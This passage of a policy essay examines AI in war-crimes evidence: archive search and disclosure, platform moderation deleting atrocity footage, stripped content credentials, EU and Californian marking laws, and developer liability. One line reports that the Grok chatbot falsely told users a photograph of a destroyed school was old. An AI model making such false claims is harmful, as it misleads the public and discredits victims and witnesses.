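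A search tool can find only the evidence in the archive. Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court* points out that some victims and witnesses cannot read, have no internet access or do not trust the portal for submitting evidence. If one community in a conflict has better internet access than another, the archive will contain more evidence from that community, and even a tool that searches the archive perfectly will reproduce the imbalance.

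Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped to build the platform. Their involvement became a more serious concern in February 2025, when the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) notes that the three suppliers are closely connected, since Accenture founded Avanade with Microsoft and owns most of it. A legal problem for one could affect work that depends on all three.

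In October 2025 the ICC was about to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office 'to remain autonomous'* (2025). The switch would reduce the court's dependence on Microsoft, but word processing is much easier to move than an evidence archive with its transcripts, tags and access records.

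Suppliers can also disrupt work without cutting off access. A company may replace the model behind its service, so that the same search gives different results. Its safety filter may block the translation of a survivor's account of rape because the text is explicit. The technicians who processed the Damascus photographs avoided these risks by running everything on machines they controlled. Small organisations may not have the staff for this, but it is more practical than it was in 2023 because there are more AI models that anyone can download.

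### What the defence needs to see

When AI only helps someone find a video, the video itself is the evidence, and the court can authenticate it in the usual way. The prosecutor might then see no reason to explain the search. The ICC's Rule 81(1) partly supports this view, because it protects a party's internal documents from disclosure, and search terms can reveal what a lawyer thinks about the case.

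A working group of the ICC Bar Association, which represents lawyers for defendants and victims, has responded to the prosecutor's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. Its *Position Paper*, dated 21 May 2025, asks for disclosure of the algorithms used in selecting evidence and in any reporting, forensic review of AI outputs, and equal access for all parties, through the court's Registry, to tools and technical experts. It also proposes a protocol or an advisory board to vet partnerships with companies such as Microsoft. The prosecutor has since issued the final policy, which covers the collection and assessment of digital evidence, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*.

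The working group sees uses for AI in sorting call records and satellite images, in translation and in helping victims to register, but it also says that "black box" algorithms are incompatible with judicial accountability. Read strictly, that would rule out most modern translation and transcription software, since nobody can fully explain why a large neural network chose one word over another. The demand makes more sense as a right to test the tool. A defence expert would learn much more from running it on 500 files whose contents are already known than from examining its millions of numerical weights.

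How much the prosecutor should disclose depends on how they use the AI's output. If a transcript, translation or face match is itself part of the evidence, the defence needs the original recording or picture, the software's raw output, every human correction and the error rates on similar material. If the prosecutor tells the judges that a search found nothing to help the accused, the search method becomes evidence too, and the prosecutor should not use rule 81(1) to withhold it. A short note on how the prosecutor's office found a video should usually be enough if a human has watched the video and a witness has authenticated it.

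None of this is possible unless investigators keep a record as they go. For each search, it should include:

- the files searched, with their hashes, and those the software skipped because it could not open them or did not support the language
- the tool, its exact version and its settings, including the threshold for flagging a file
- the search terms, example pictures or questions, and who entered them and when
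- every file flagged or discarded, with its score
- what human reviewers changed or rejected
- the size and results of any check on the discarded files

The list of skipped files is easy to forget. If the tool could not process 30,000 recordings in a local language, their relevance is still unknown, and somebody has to review them. The exact version of the model matters because a trial may start ten years after the search. By then an online model may no longer exist, whereas an archive that ran a downloaded model can keep a copy.

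A defence lawyer can use this record to challenge specific choices in the search. If the threshold was 0.8, the lawyer can ask how many more files a threshold of 0.6 would have flagged. If the search used one spelling of the accused's name, the lawyer can supply others.

The defence often cannot search the archive itself, because the files may identify witnesses whom the accused's supporters could harm. A neutral expert could run the defence's searches without telling the prosecutor what they were, and give the results to the judges, who would decide what the defence may see. This would work less well for material held by other bodies. IIIM (2026) says the Syria mechanism never shares material without the provider's consent. A search of its archive could therefore find a video supporting an alibi that the defence might be unable to obtain.

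## What platforms label, strip and delete

Social media companies use AI to remove violent posts, and the software often cannot distinguish a killer's boast from a witness's evidence. If a platform deletes a video before anyone saves it, no search tool can find it. Even if a video stays online, uploading it usually strips out data about its origin, and platforms' labels for AI content are unreliable.

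### How moderation removes evidence

Platforms find violent posts automatically in two main ways. The first is a classifier, trained on examples, that scores each new post for a category such as graphic violence. The platform may delete high-scoring posts at once and send doubtful ones to a human moderator. The second method is hash-matching. When one company decides that a video is terrorist content, it can add the video's hash to a shared database, and other companies can then block copies during upload. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to set up this database in 2016, and by July 2020 it held more than 300,000 hashes.

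Both methods handle context badly. Islamic State might post an execution video to attract recruits, and a Syrian activist might repost it to get the killers identified. If the two files are identical, they have the same hash. Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, told the Taipei Times (2020) that "AI is notoriously context-blind."

Automated systems can also remove videos before archivists can save them. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in 2020, reports that YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos between January and March that year. Software flagged 93% of them, and YouTube removed half of those, about 2.8 million, before any user had watched them, so no outside archive could have copied them. Nobody outside the company can check what they showed, but most were probably worthless as evidence, since YouTube classed 37% of all its removals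 as spam or scams and only 11% as violent or graphic.

In the same three months, Facebook removed 25.5 million items as graphic violence. Users appealed against fewer than 2% of these removals, and Facebook reversed about a quarter of the decisions they challenged. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all removals may be much lower than a quarter. But some people with good cases cannot appeal. Islamic State executed Al-Mutez Billah, a 21-year-old Syrian citizen-journalist, for documenting the war. Three years later, in 2017, YouTube's software deleted his channel. According to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021), nobody could get it restored because he was dead.

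### What the Syrian Archive saved

The Syrian Archive, founded in 2014, is now part of Mnemonic, a non-profit that also archives footage from Ukraine. Its staff copy videos to their own servers as soon as they find them, then compare the collection with what is still online. This lets them count the videos that have disappeared and ask platforms to restore the ones they removed.

The losses rose sharply in mid-2017, when YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. Hadi al-Khatib, the archive's co-founder, told The New Arab that YouTube had shut about 180 channels connected with Syria within months. His group got about 20 back, with some 400,000 videos. By March 2021, the group had helped restore more than 650,000 videos.

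| Collection | Items checked | No longer online |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos, June 2020 | Nearly 1.75 million | 21% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos, June 2020 | 444,199 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets, June 2020 | 192,998 | 8% |
| Posts cited in Human Rights Watch reports, 2020 | 5,396 | 11% |

By March 2021, the share missing from the Syrian Archive's YouTube collection had reached almost a quarter. The archives' figures overstate what platforms removed, because they include videos that users deleted themselves, perhaps out of fear. But they also leave out everything that disappeared before an archivist found it, so the true loss is larger. No one can say which effect is bigger.

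In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat found a high-definition YouTube video of an airstrike in Yemen four years earlier. Amnesty International had concluded that the strike killed at least 55 civilians. The video showed the falling munition, the children it killed and enough of the landscape to establish the location. It had been online for years, but it was gone when Waters went back the next day. YouTube did not give him a copy, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had one.

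Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for Ukraine, Gaza or Sudan, but the problem appears to have continued. The BBC's *War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* reports that when its journalists tried to upload footage of attacks on civilians in Ukraine, the platforms swiftly deleted it. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. For almost 30% of them, all ten Arab annotators found no violation of Facebook's rules. Perhaps few of these posts were evidence of a crime, but a company that misjudges ordinary Arabic posts is likely to misjudge captions on war footage too.

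Platforms also delete evidence for legal reasons. In October 2025 YouTube closed the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups after the United States imposed sanctions on them. *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) reports that the deleted material included an investigation into the killing of a Palestinian American journalist. Copies stored outside YouTube could have preserved the videos, though a better classifier would not have prevented their deletion.

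### What an upload strips out

In October 2025 Washington Post reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had content credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the eight platforms, help run the coalition that develops the content credentials standard.

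This test used a fake, but the same processing would probably remove a camera's signature from a genuine video. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that platforms preserve credentials. Until they do, a witness should keep the original and send investigators the file itself, not a link.

### Which AI content gets a label

A platform can read a file's metadata, add an "AI" label and still discard the metadata. Labelling has improved somewhat since late 2025, but there is no sign that platforms preserve metadata any better. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

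IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that the platforms look for different signals. OpenAI and Google put content credentials in their output. Meta's AI tool uses a simpler tag that IPTC designed for photo metadata.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's credentials, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's tag, but not Google's credentials |
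| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's output, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Meta's tag on some images, but apparently no credentials |

These were easy cases because the tester used well-known tools and did not try to hide anything. A missing label, like a missing watermark, is therefore almost no evidence that a file is genuine.

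### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, smoke and some unrealistic white birds, with the on-screen text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Missiles were falling on Haifa at about that time. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The post had more than 700,000 views.

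Six users reported the post, but Meta's software did not prioritize it for human review. Another classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. AFP debunked what appears to be the same video on TikTok, but Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical copies, and the added text may have made this one too different to qualify.

One of the users appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), published on 10 March, describes Meta's three labels for such material. Meta adds "AI Info" automatically, but only to still images with the right metadata. For video and audio, it relies on users to disclose that they used AI. "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" are for material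 that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter, and only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply them. If a user posts a fake video without disclosing the use of AI, it will therefore get no label unless it reaches those staff. They did not review the Haifa video until the Board took the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up because it was unlikely to cause imminent violence. But it ruled that Meta should have labelled the video "High Risk AI". It also criticised Meta for concluding that the post broke no rules because no outside partner had flagged it, rather than assessing the harm itself. Meta's labels do not reduce how widely a post spreads, and some Board members wanted the company to stop recommending such posts or show them to fewer people.

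The Board's questions also prompted Meta to investigate the page, which had been eligible to earn money from its followers. Meta disabled three accounts behind it for violations that included misrepresenting identity and artificially boosting engagement. Disabling the accounts removed the page and the video.

The Board made seven recommendations. Meta answered on 8 May, according to Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

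| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| In a crisis, look for dangerous falsehoods without waiting for outside partners | Says its existing processes cover this |
| Show users content credentials whenever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Add credentials and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
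| Use the two "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair, called the refusal to write separate rules a missed opportunity. He notes that Meta has fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, but that a few have been "under assessment" for more than two years. Meta has not committed to the recommendation on "High Risk" labels, the one that would have made the most difference to the Haifa video.

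Deleting the page was a reasonable penalty, but it also removed investigators' access to the fake. If a copy turned up in a case file years later, a lawyer might need the original post to show where the copy came from. Human Rights Watch wants someone to preserve both footage of real crimes and material that platforms remove because of fake accounts.

### Getting deleted material back

Police in most countries can get a court order for deleted posts. The ICC and UN investigators cannot compel a foreign company to hand them over, so the ICC sometimes asks police in a member state to get an order on its behalf. Twitter told Human Rights Watch that the US Stored Communications Act forbids it from giving users' content to anyone who cannot obtain a warrant.

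Investigators also have to know what to ask for and ask for it in time. A European war crimes officer told Human Rights Watch that a deleted post almost always leaves a trace, because other people have mentioned it. A video that software blocks during upload may leave no trace. Facebook said it would preserve content for 90 days after a valid request, but atrocity investigations often begin years after the events.

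The Gambia went to a US court to get evidence from Facebook for its genocide case against Myanmar. In September 2021 a magistrate judge ordered Facebook to hand over material from accounts it had deleted for their role in the violence against the Rohingya. In December a district judge set aside much of the order, ruling that the Stored Communications Act also protects deleted content.

No general law seems to require platforms to keep removed posts as possible evidence of war crimes. The closest is the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022. Platforms must remove such content within an hour of an official order and then keep it for six months, for appeals and terrorism investigations. This duty does not cover videos that platforms remove merely for being gruesome. Separate EU rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 2026, let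 prosecutors in one member state order a service provider in another to preserve or produce data. These rules could help a war crimes prosecutor in Frankfurt or Paris, but the ICC and the UN mechanisms cannot issue such orders themselves.

### Evidence lockers

Some human rights groups and scholars want independent archives, often called evidence lockers, to store what platforms take down. Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice* describes them as "freestanding repositories". Human Rights Watch points to the US system for handling images of child sexual abuse, which requires platforms to remove the images, preserve them for a time and send copies to a non-profit centre that the law allows to hold them. The archive Human Rights Watch proposes for atrocity evidence would be independent of governments and work like a library with restricted access.

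The Oversight Board has suggested a smaller step, which is for Meta to publish a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with the authorities. It recommended this in 2023 after reviewing a video that showed identifiable Armenian prisoners of war, and it let the video stay up behind a warning screen. TRIAL International (2023), which represents victims of international crimes, had urged the Board to consider the importance of preserving such material. Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* lists the company's response as "implementing in part".

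Preserving evidence need not conflict with victims' privacy, because a platform can remove a video from public view and still save a copy. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity", and in a later case the Oversight Board criticised Meta for being too slow to remove a video of a captive held by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. Just Security also suggests measures milder than removal, such as blurring the picture or showing a post only to people who have a direct link.

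The danger to people who post is harder to avoid. Investigators told Human Rights Watch that they need data about the uploader as well as the video. That data could help them find a witness, but a government could use it to find and punish the same person. Mnemonic therefore opposes saving posts indiscriminately, even though its own archives depend on preservation. A locker could reduce the risk by storing account data separately and releasing it only under a court order.

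Under terrorism laws, an archive would need legal permission to hold Islamic State videos. Automatic reports to the police could also harm innocent people. A child protection worker told Human Rights Watch that the American centre had sometimes wrongly reported lawful images. Mistakes would probably be more common with war footage, because it takes context to distinguish a witness from a supporter. Human Rights Watch would not require its proposed archive to notify the police.

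It would open the archive to journalists, academics and civil society groups as well as national and international investigators. Defence lawyers are not on its list, though a deleted video might support an alibi. If only investigators can use a locker, the defence will depend on them to find and disclose such a video.

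## What AI developers owe to victims, witnesses and the accused

Platforms control what happens to a video after someone uploads it, but AI developers decide earlier what their models will produce and whether anyone can trace the result. Many who live with the consequences are affected third parties, people whom an AI product harms or endangers even though they never used or bought it.

Strangers took Saeed Ismail for an AI invention because of the lettering on his blanket. Almaz, a human rights defender from Tigray, faced edited pictures and videos meant to discredit her. A man who was nowhere near a killing can become a suspect if someone asks a chatbot to unmask the gunman and it generates a face that looks like his. In *Hernandez*, an innocent person faced criminal charges because of false recordings, though nobody has established whether AI made them.

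Alimardani and Rigot argue that technology companies have both the resources and an obligation to help. The source of that obligation is less clear. Ismail never agreed to any developer's terms of service, so he cannot sue for a breach of them as a customer could. For the same reason, clauses that limit a developer's liability or force disputes into arbitration should not normally bind him.

### Laws on marking AI output

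The clearest legal duties are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and in California's AI Transparency Act. Both require developers to mark what their systems generate.

| | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Developers that offer generative systems in the EU | Developers of systems with more than a million monthly users |
| What they must do | Mark images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them as artificial | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; offer users a visible label; provide a free tool for checking whether their own system made an item |
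| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, delayed from 1 January |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Who enforces it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state attorney general and local government lawyers |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm the August date. In July 2026 European Union lawmakers gave developers of existing systems four extra months to add the marks, and that period ended on 2 December. Developers need not mark content that was already circulating in August, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. American and Chinese companies must comply if they offer their systems in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne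 Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Neither law gives a harmed person a right to compensation. Anyone may complain to an authority about a breach of the EU act, but any fine goes to public funds. The act also lets consumer groups bring collective actions, but only on behalf of consumers, so these would not help a survivor in Gaza who has bought nothing. In California, only government lawyers can seek the penalty.

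A developer can obey both laws while a customer uses its system to generate a realistic depiction of a massacre. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* stresses that Article 50 requires openness about AI use but does not restrict it. The July amendments go further by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which could protect a witness threatened with a sexual deepfake. No equivalent ban covers systems that generate images of a named man shooting a prisoner.

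Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose this, except for purely personal, non-professional use. An anonymous poster who fakes an atrocity at home may therefore have no duty to label it. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover an army's own video generator. Standard editing needs no mark unless it substantially changes the content. Software that brightens a dark frame should qualify for this exception, but a tool that turns a phone into a gun, as in the enhanced picture of Alex Pretti, should not.

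Article 50 requires the marks to be robust only "as far as technically feasible". Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva treat it as a duty that a developer fulfils by satisfying an auditor, and propose a numerical test. After six standard changes, such as recompression, software should still find the mark in at least 70% of generated items and wrongly report a mark in at most 1 in 10,000 natural items. In their experiment, which allowed ten times as many false alarms, the best watermark survived in only 67% of items after another model had redrawn them. None of the watermarks they tested would pass if an auditor included redrawing among the changes.

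The EU's voluntary code of practice partly addresses this by asking developers to use several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Following the code does not guarantee compliance, and the EU's July amendments describe such codes as having limited legal effect.

For victims, the disclosure California requires may be more useful than the penalties. It must include the names of the company and the system, and the time of creation. If the disclosure has survived, someone who finds himself in a fake execution video could use the company's free tool to learn who made the model. He would then at least know whom to ask for help or sue.

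Protections for accused people have been delayed. The AI Act classes systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk, which could include a detector run on a suspect's alibi video. Developers of these systems will have to meet standards for accuracy, documentation and human oversight, but the July amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Cause, contribution and connection

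The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover harm to anyone, whether or not that person is a customer. They are not law, though Google, Meta and Microsoft have said they follow them. What a company should do depends on its part in the harm:

- If it causes the harm through its own actions, it should stop and provide a remedy.
- If it contributes, for example by enabling someone else to do the harm, it should end its contribution, press the others to stop and help to provide a remedy.
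- If it has not contributed but a business relationship links its product to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has. It need not provide a remedy itself.

Suppose a customer uses a video model to fake a massacre, and a mob attacks the people blamed in the video. The developer did not choose the scene, so it would be hard to say the developer caused the attack. To decide whether a company contributed to a harm, John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, suggested considering how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and how good its precautions were.

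A developer that sold a version of the model that left its videos unmarked, and ignored complaints about the customer, would have contributed to the attack. A developer that marked the video, tested the model for this kind of misuse and closed the account within hours would have a good argument that its product was only linked to the attack. The same fake could therefore oblige the first developer, but not the second, to help the victims.

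A chatbot can also harm victims when nobody has forged anything. Grok itself generated the false statement to users that the photograph of the destroyed school in Minab was old. The role of its developer, xAI, in that harm was much more direct than a video model maker's role in a customer's forgery. A remedy could include publicly correcting the answer and notifying the users who received it.

Ismail's case is the hardest to fit into the Principles. His accuser looked at a blanket and drew a conclusion without needing any AI output. No company's product generated a false statement about him, and no business relationship connected a developer to the accusation. On an ordinary reading, no single developer caused his ordeal, contributed to it or was linked to it.

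Nobody has measured how much of the disbelief comes from AI. This weakens the argument that all developers of image models contributed to it together, as many factories might each release a little waste into a river, because scientists can measure that waste and often trace it. Schiff and colleagues could not show that falsely calling a report misinformation works better than a plain denial.

The remaining argument is a moral one. Developers profit from a technology that has made it more expensive for strangers to prove that they are telling the truth, so in fairness they should pay part of that expense. This gives the industry a good reason to fund verification, but it only weakly supports making one company compensate Ismail.

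Under the Principles, companies should also offer a way to complain that is open to everyone they affect. A developer could test its own system by checking whether a survivor with no account can use Arabic to report a fake of himself, reach a person and get an answer. A complaints form that only appears after a user logs in would fail this test.

### Suing a developer

A lawsuit would raise narrower questions. Suppose a forger uses a video model to put a refugee's face on the soldier who shoots the kneeling man, and the refugee's neighbours see the clip and beat him. If the refugee sues the model's developer for negligence, he has to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused his injury and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

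He has never dealt with the developer, but that need not defeat his claim. Since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), American courts have accepted that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people it never dealt with, which is why a pedestrian can sue over a car's faulty brakes. The developer would also struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, given how many war fakes people published in 2026. The forger's crime doesn't automatically protect the developer either, because a court can still hold a company liable if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless.

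Judges worry about liability without limits. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court held that the companies owed them no duty, citing the very large number of possible claimants and the long chain between a manufacturer and any one shooting. An AI developer with millions of users would make the same arguments.

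Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. The refugee has to show which model made the clip, and a forger can remove the mark that identifies it. He also has to show that more care by the developer would have prevented the beating. If he complains that the developer added no watermark, its lawyers can reply that the forger would have removed it, or that the platform would not have shown viewers a label anyway. He would have a stronger case if the forger had given the model a photograph of him and asked it to show him killing someone, because a simple block might have prevented the clip from being made.

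Developers have an incentive to keep poor records of their models' output, because a company without good records is harder to identify as a defendant. Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs sue without identifying which company made the product that harmed them. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by the drug DES sue its manufacturers, with each company liable in proportion to its market share. But those companies had all sold essentially the same drug, while video models differ in their safeguards and in how well they mark their output.

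In negligence cases, courts compensate lost time, reputation and perhaps donations, which are Ismail's losses, less readily than physical injuries like the refugee's. Defamation law protects reputation, but Ismail's main claim would be against the person who published the accusation. A claim against the developer may fail even when its model generated the false accusation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the report.

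European product liability law will become somewhat more favourable to claimants. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. A third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so damage to a reputation is not enough by itself. The refugee might have a claim, but Ismail would need a medical diagnosis and proof that a defective product caused the harm.

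No court seems to have ordered a developer to compensate the victim of a fake atrocity video. For now, the threat of a lawsuit probably matters most to companies that ignored specific warnings, because a claimant could prove what they knew.

### Complicity in the atrocity

Criminal law requires much more than carelessness. The ICC can try only individuals, so it can prosecute a company's executives and employees but not the company itself. In December 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor issued its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which commits to investigating crimes committed in the course of business equally with other crimes. The policy covers people who use digital means to help with a crime as well as those who commit it. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to new technologies.

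Chatham House's *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026) explains why few technology executives would be guilty of assisting an atrocity. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The head of a company may know that soldiers misuse its video model and still have no purpose beyond earning money. By contrast, Chatham House describes an authoritarian leader who develops home-grown digital services to carry out the regime's criminal policies. The executives who run those services could well share that purpose.

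Under a less demanding form of responsibility, a person can be guilty if he intentionally contributes to the crime of a group acting with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. He need not belong to the group or want the crime to happen. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's earlier *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) suggested that this form might be especially effective against people who help with digital crimes.

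Suppose an army unit is clearing villages by killing their inhabitants, and it pays a company for fake videos announcing a ceasefire to lure families out. An executive who learns the plan and renews the contract has contributed to the killings knowing what the unit intends, but an executive has not knowingly contributed if the unit simply uses the company's model through an ordinary account, one among millions.

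Under the final policy, the prosecutor's office may contact a company or an employee and put them "on notice" of their alleged involvement, after which they could hardly claim ignorance. Once notified, a company that holds proceeds or tools of the crime may also no longer count as an innocent third party whose property is safe from seizure. The office may also use the contact to prompt an internal inquiry.

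The ICC has accepted that help given after a crime can count as assistance if the parties agreed on it beforehand. A propagandist who promises a commander before a massacre that he will flood the internet with fake videos to hide it could therefore be an accomplice, if he acts for the required purpose. Someone who hears of the massacre a week later and calls footage of it fake has not assisted the crime, even if his denial helps the killers. A few countries punish such denial separately. Bulgaria's criminal code allows one to five years in prison for a person who denies a crime against peace and humanity and thereby creates a risk of violence or hatred.

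Some national laws on complicity are also broader than the Rome Statute. In the United Kingdom, a person who intends to assist a crime can be complicit even if they are indifferent to whether it happens. France can prosecute companies as well as people. In 2021, in a case about the cement maker Lafarge's payments to Islamic State in Syria, France's highest court ruled that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know of the crimes and facilitate them. A developer with a military customer might therefore face more legal risk in French courts than its executives would at the International Criminal Court.

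It is still unclear how these rules apply when an AI system does something its makers did not foresee. The ICC Bar Association's working group complained that the draft policy said too little about intent and control where opaque systems influence human decisions. The draft applied the ordinary requirement of a guilty mind. Developers are therefore protected from criminal punishment for accidents, which leaves the victims without a criminal case.

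### False evidence and attacks on witnesses

Article 70 of the Rome Statute protects the ICC's proceedings by making it a crime to present evidence that a party knows is false or forged, to tamper with evidence, or to intimidate or retaliate against a witness. The maximum sentence is five years. Unlike for a war crime, the prosecutor does not have to show that the offence is grave enough for the ICC.

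Under the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's draft policy, someone who uses AI to manipulate a video, intending and knowing that another person will present it to the court, could be guilty together with that person. Circulating a deepfake that harms a witness's reputation could count as intimidation or retaliation. According to Digital Watch, the final policy also covers digital interference with evidence, witnesses and proceedings, but no publicly known ICC case has focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

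Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* suggests that deepfaked evidence may be simpler to prosecute than cyberattacks on power stations or hospitals. The prosecutor would still have to identify the forger and prove what they intended. If someone fakes a massacre to win followers on X, an archivist saves the video, and a lawyer submits it in good faith years later, the court would have false evidence but could not punish anyone for it under article 70 of the Rome Statute.

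A developer whose model made the forgery is in a similar position, because it did not know that anyone would take the video to court. But it may hold the best evidence of who made it. If its records show which account produced the clip and when, a court could use them to convict the forger and free the person he framed.

### Records that can confirm a fake

Developers already have some ways to recognise their own output. When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, it said it had search tools that could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. An innocent defendant could ask for such a search, but the tools were for the company's own use.

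A developer could offer a limited version without storing prompts. It would keep a perceptual hash of each picture or video frame its system generates, the set of 64 yes-or-no answers that stays almost the same when someone re-encodes the file. An investigator or defence lawyer would submit a disputed picture and learn whether it matched a stored hash and, if so, when the system made the original.

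The company would have to choose carefully how close a match must be. Suppose it has stored hashes of 10 billion pictures. If each of the 64 answers in a hash were a coin toss, and the search allowed up to three to differ, a genuine photograph would match something by chance about once in 42,000 searches. If the search allowed up to ten to differ, to catch more heavily edited pictures, each search would return about 100 false matches. The hashes of real pictures are more alike than coin tosses would make them, so false matches would be more common than this. A person should therefore compare the disputed picture with the AI-generated original before anyone calls it a fake. The company would have to keep that original or be able to generate it again.

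A match could settle a dispute, but a search that found no match would not prove much. In the archive of 1,000 clips with 50 fakes, if half the fakes came from companies that kept such records and the searches found 90% of those, they would expose about 22 fakes. Among the clips without a match, the share of fakes would fall from 5% to just under 3%. That would be useful support for a genuine video, but far from enough to answer someone determined to call it fake.

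International trials may begin ten years after the events, so these records would have to outlast the model and perhaps the product. A developer that closes a video service could deposit the hashes with an independent body instead of deleting them. It could also name a contact for war crimes investigators and promise to preserve relevant records when they ask. Developers should offer the same help to defence lawyers, who have less power to demand it.

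### Tools for the people who verify

Alimardani and Rigot would rather treat wartime denial as a problem of witnessing than of content, because spotting fakes after they spread always comes too late. They want to protect the people who record atrocities, and to prepare genuine records to withstand claims of fakery before anyone makes them. They want cameras and editing tools to record provenance by default, and they want records that show how someone used AI in a picture instead of simply labelling it "AI". They also recommend messaging apps such as Briar that work when a government cuts the internet, and archives with copies in several places.

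Developers' published commitments deal mostly with AI-generated content. In 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would develop watermarking or provenance systems for AI-generated sound and pictures. Google later let users of its Gemini app check images and videos for SynthID, its hidden watermark. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, offered a public tool for checking whether its software had produced a recording. Such a tool could help someone investigating a commander's supposed radio message.

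Each of these checks works mainly on one company's output. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that its detector, which it opened to selected researchers, recognised about 98% of images from its own DALL-E 3 model but only 5 to 10% of images from other companies' models. A fact-checker in Sudan needs a single tool that checks a file for every major developer's marks, is in a language she reads and works on a slow connection. The companies could build it together and accept sensitive footage from verified groups without storing it.

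Funding from developers would also help. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI created a $2 million fund for education about AI, aimed at voters and vulnerable communities. No major developer seems to have made a comparable public commitment to archives of atrocity footage or to the forensic experts who examine it. An ICC defence team that can afford only 30 days of expert time would benefit from a developer-funded pool of independent experts. Developers should have no say in which cases those experts take, since the companies' products may be in dispute.

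Chatham House also recommends that companies selling to clients in conflict zones decide in advance which warning signs will trigger a review and who can stop the service. This matters more for a contract with an army than for a public app, because the developer knows who the customer is and can ask what the system is for.

### Rules for refusing requests

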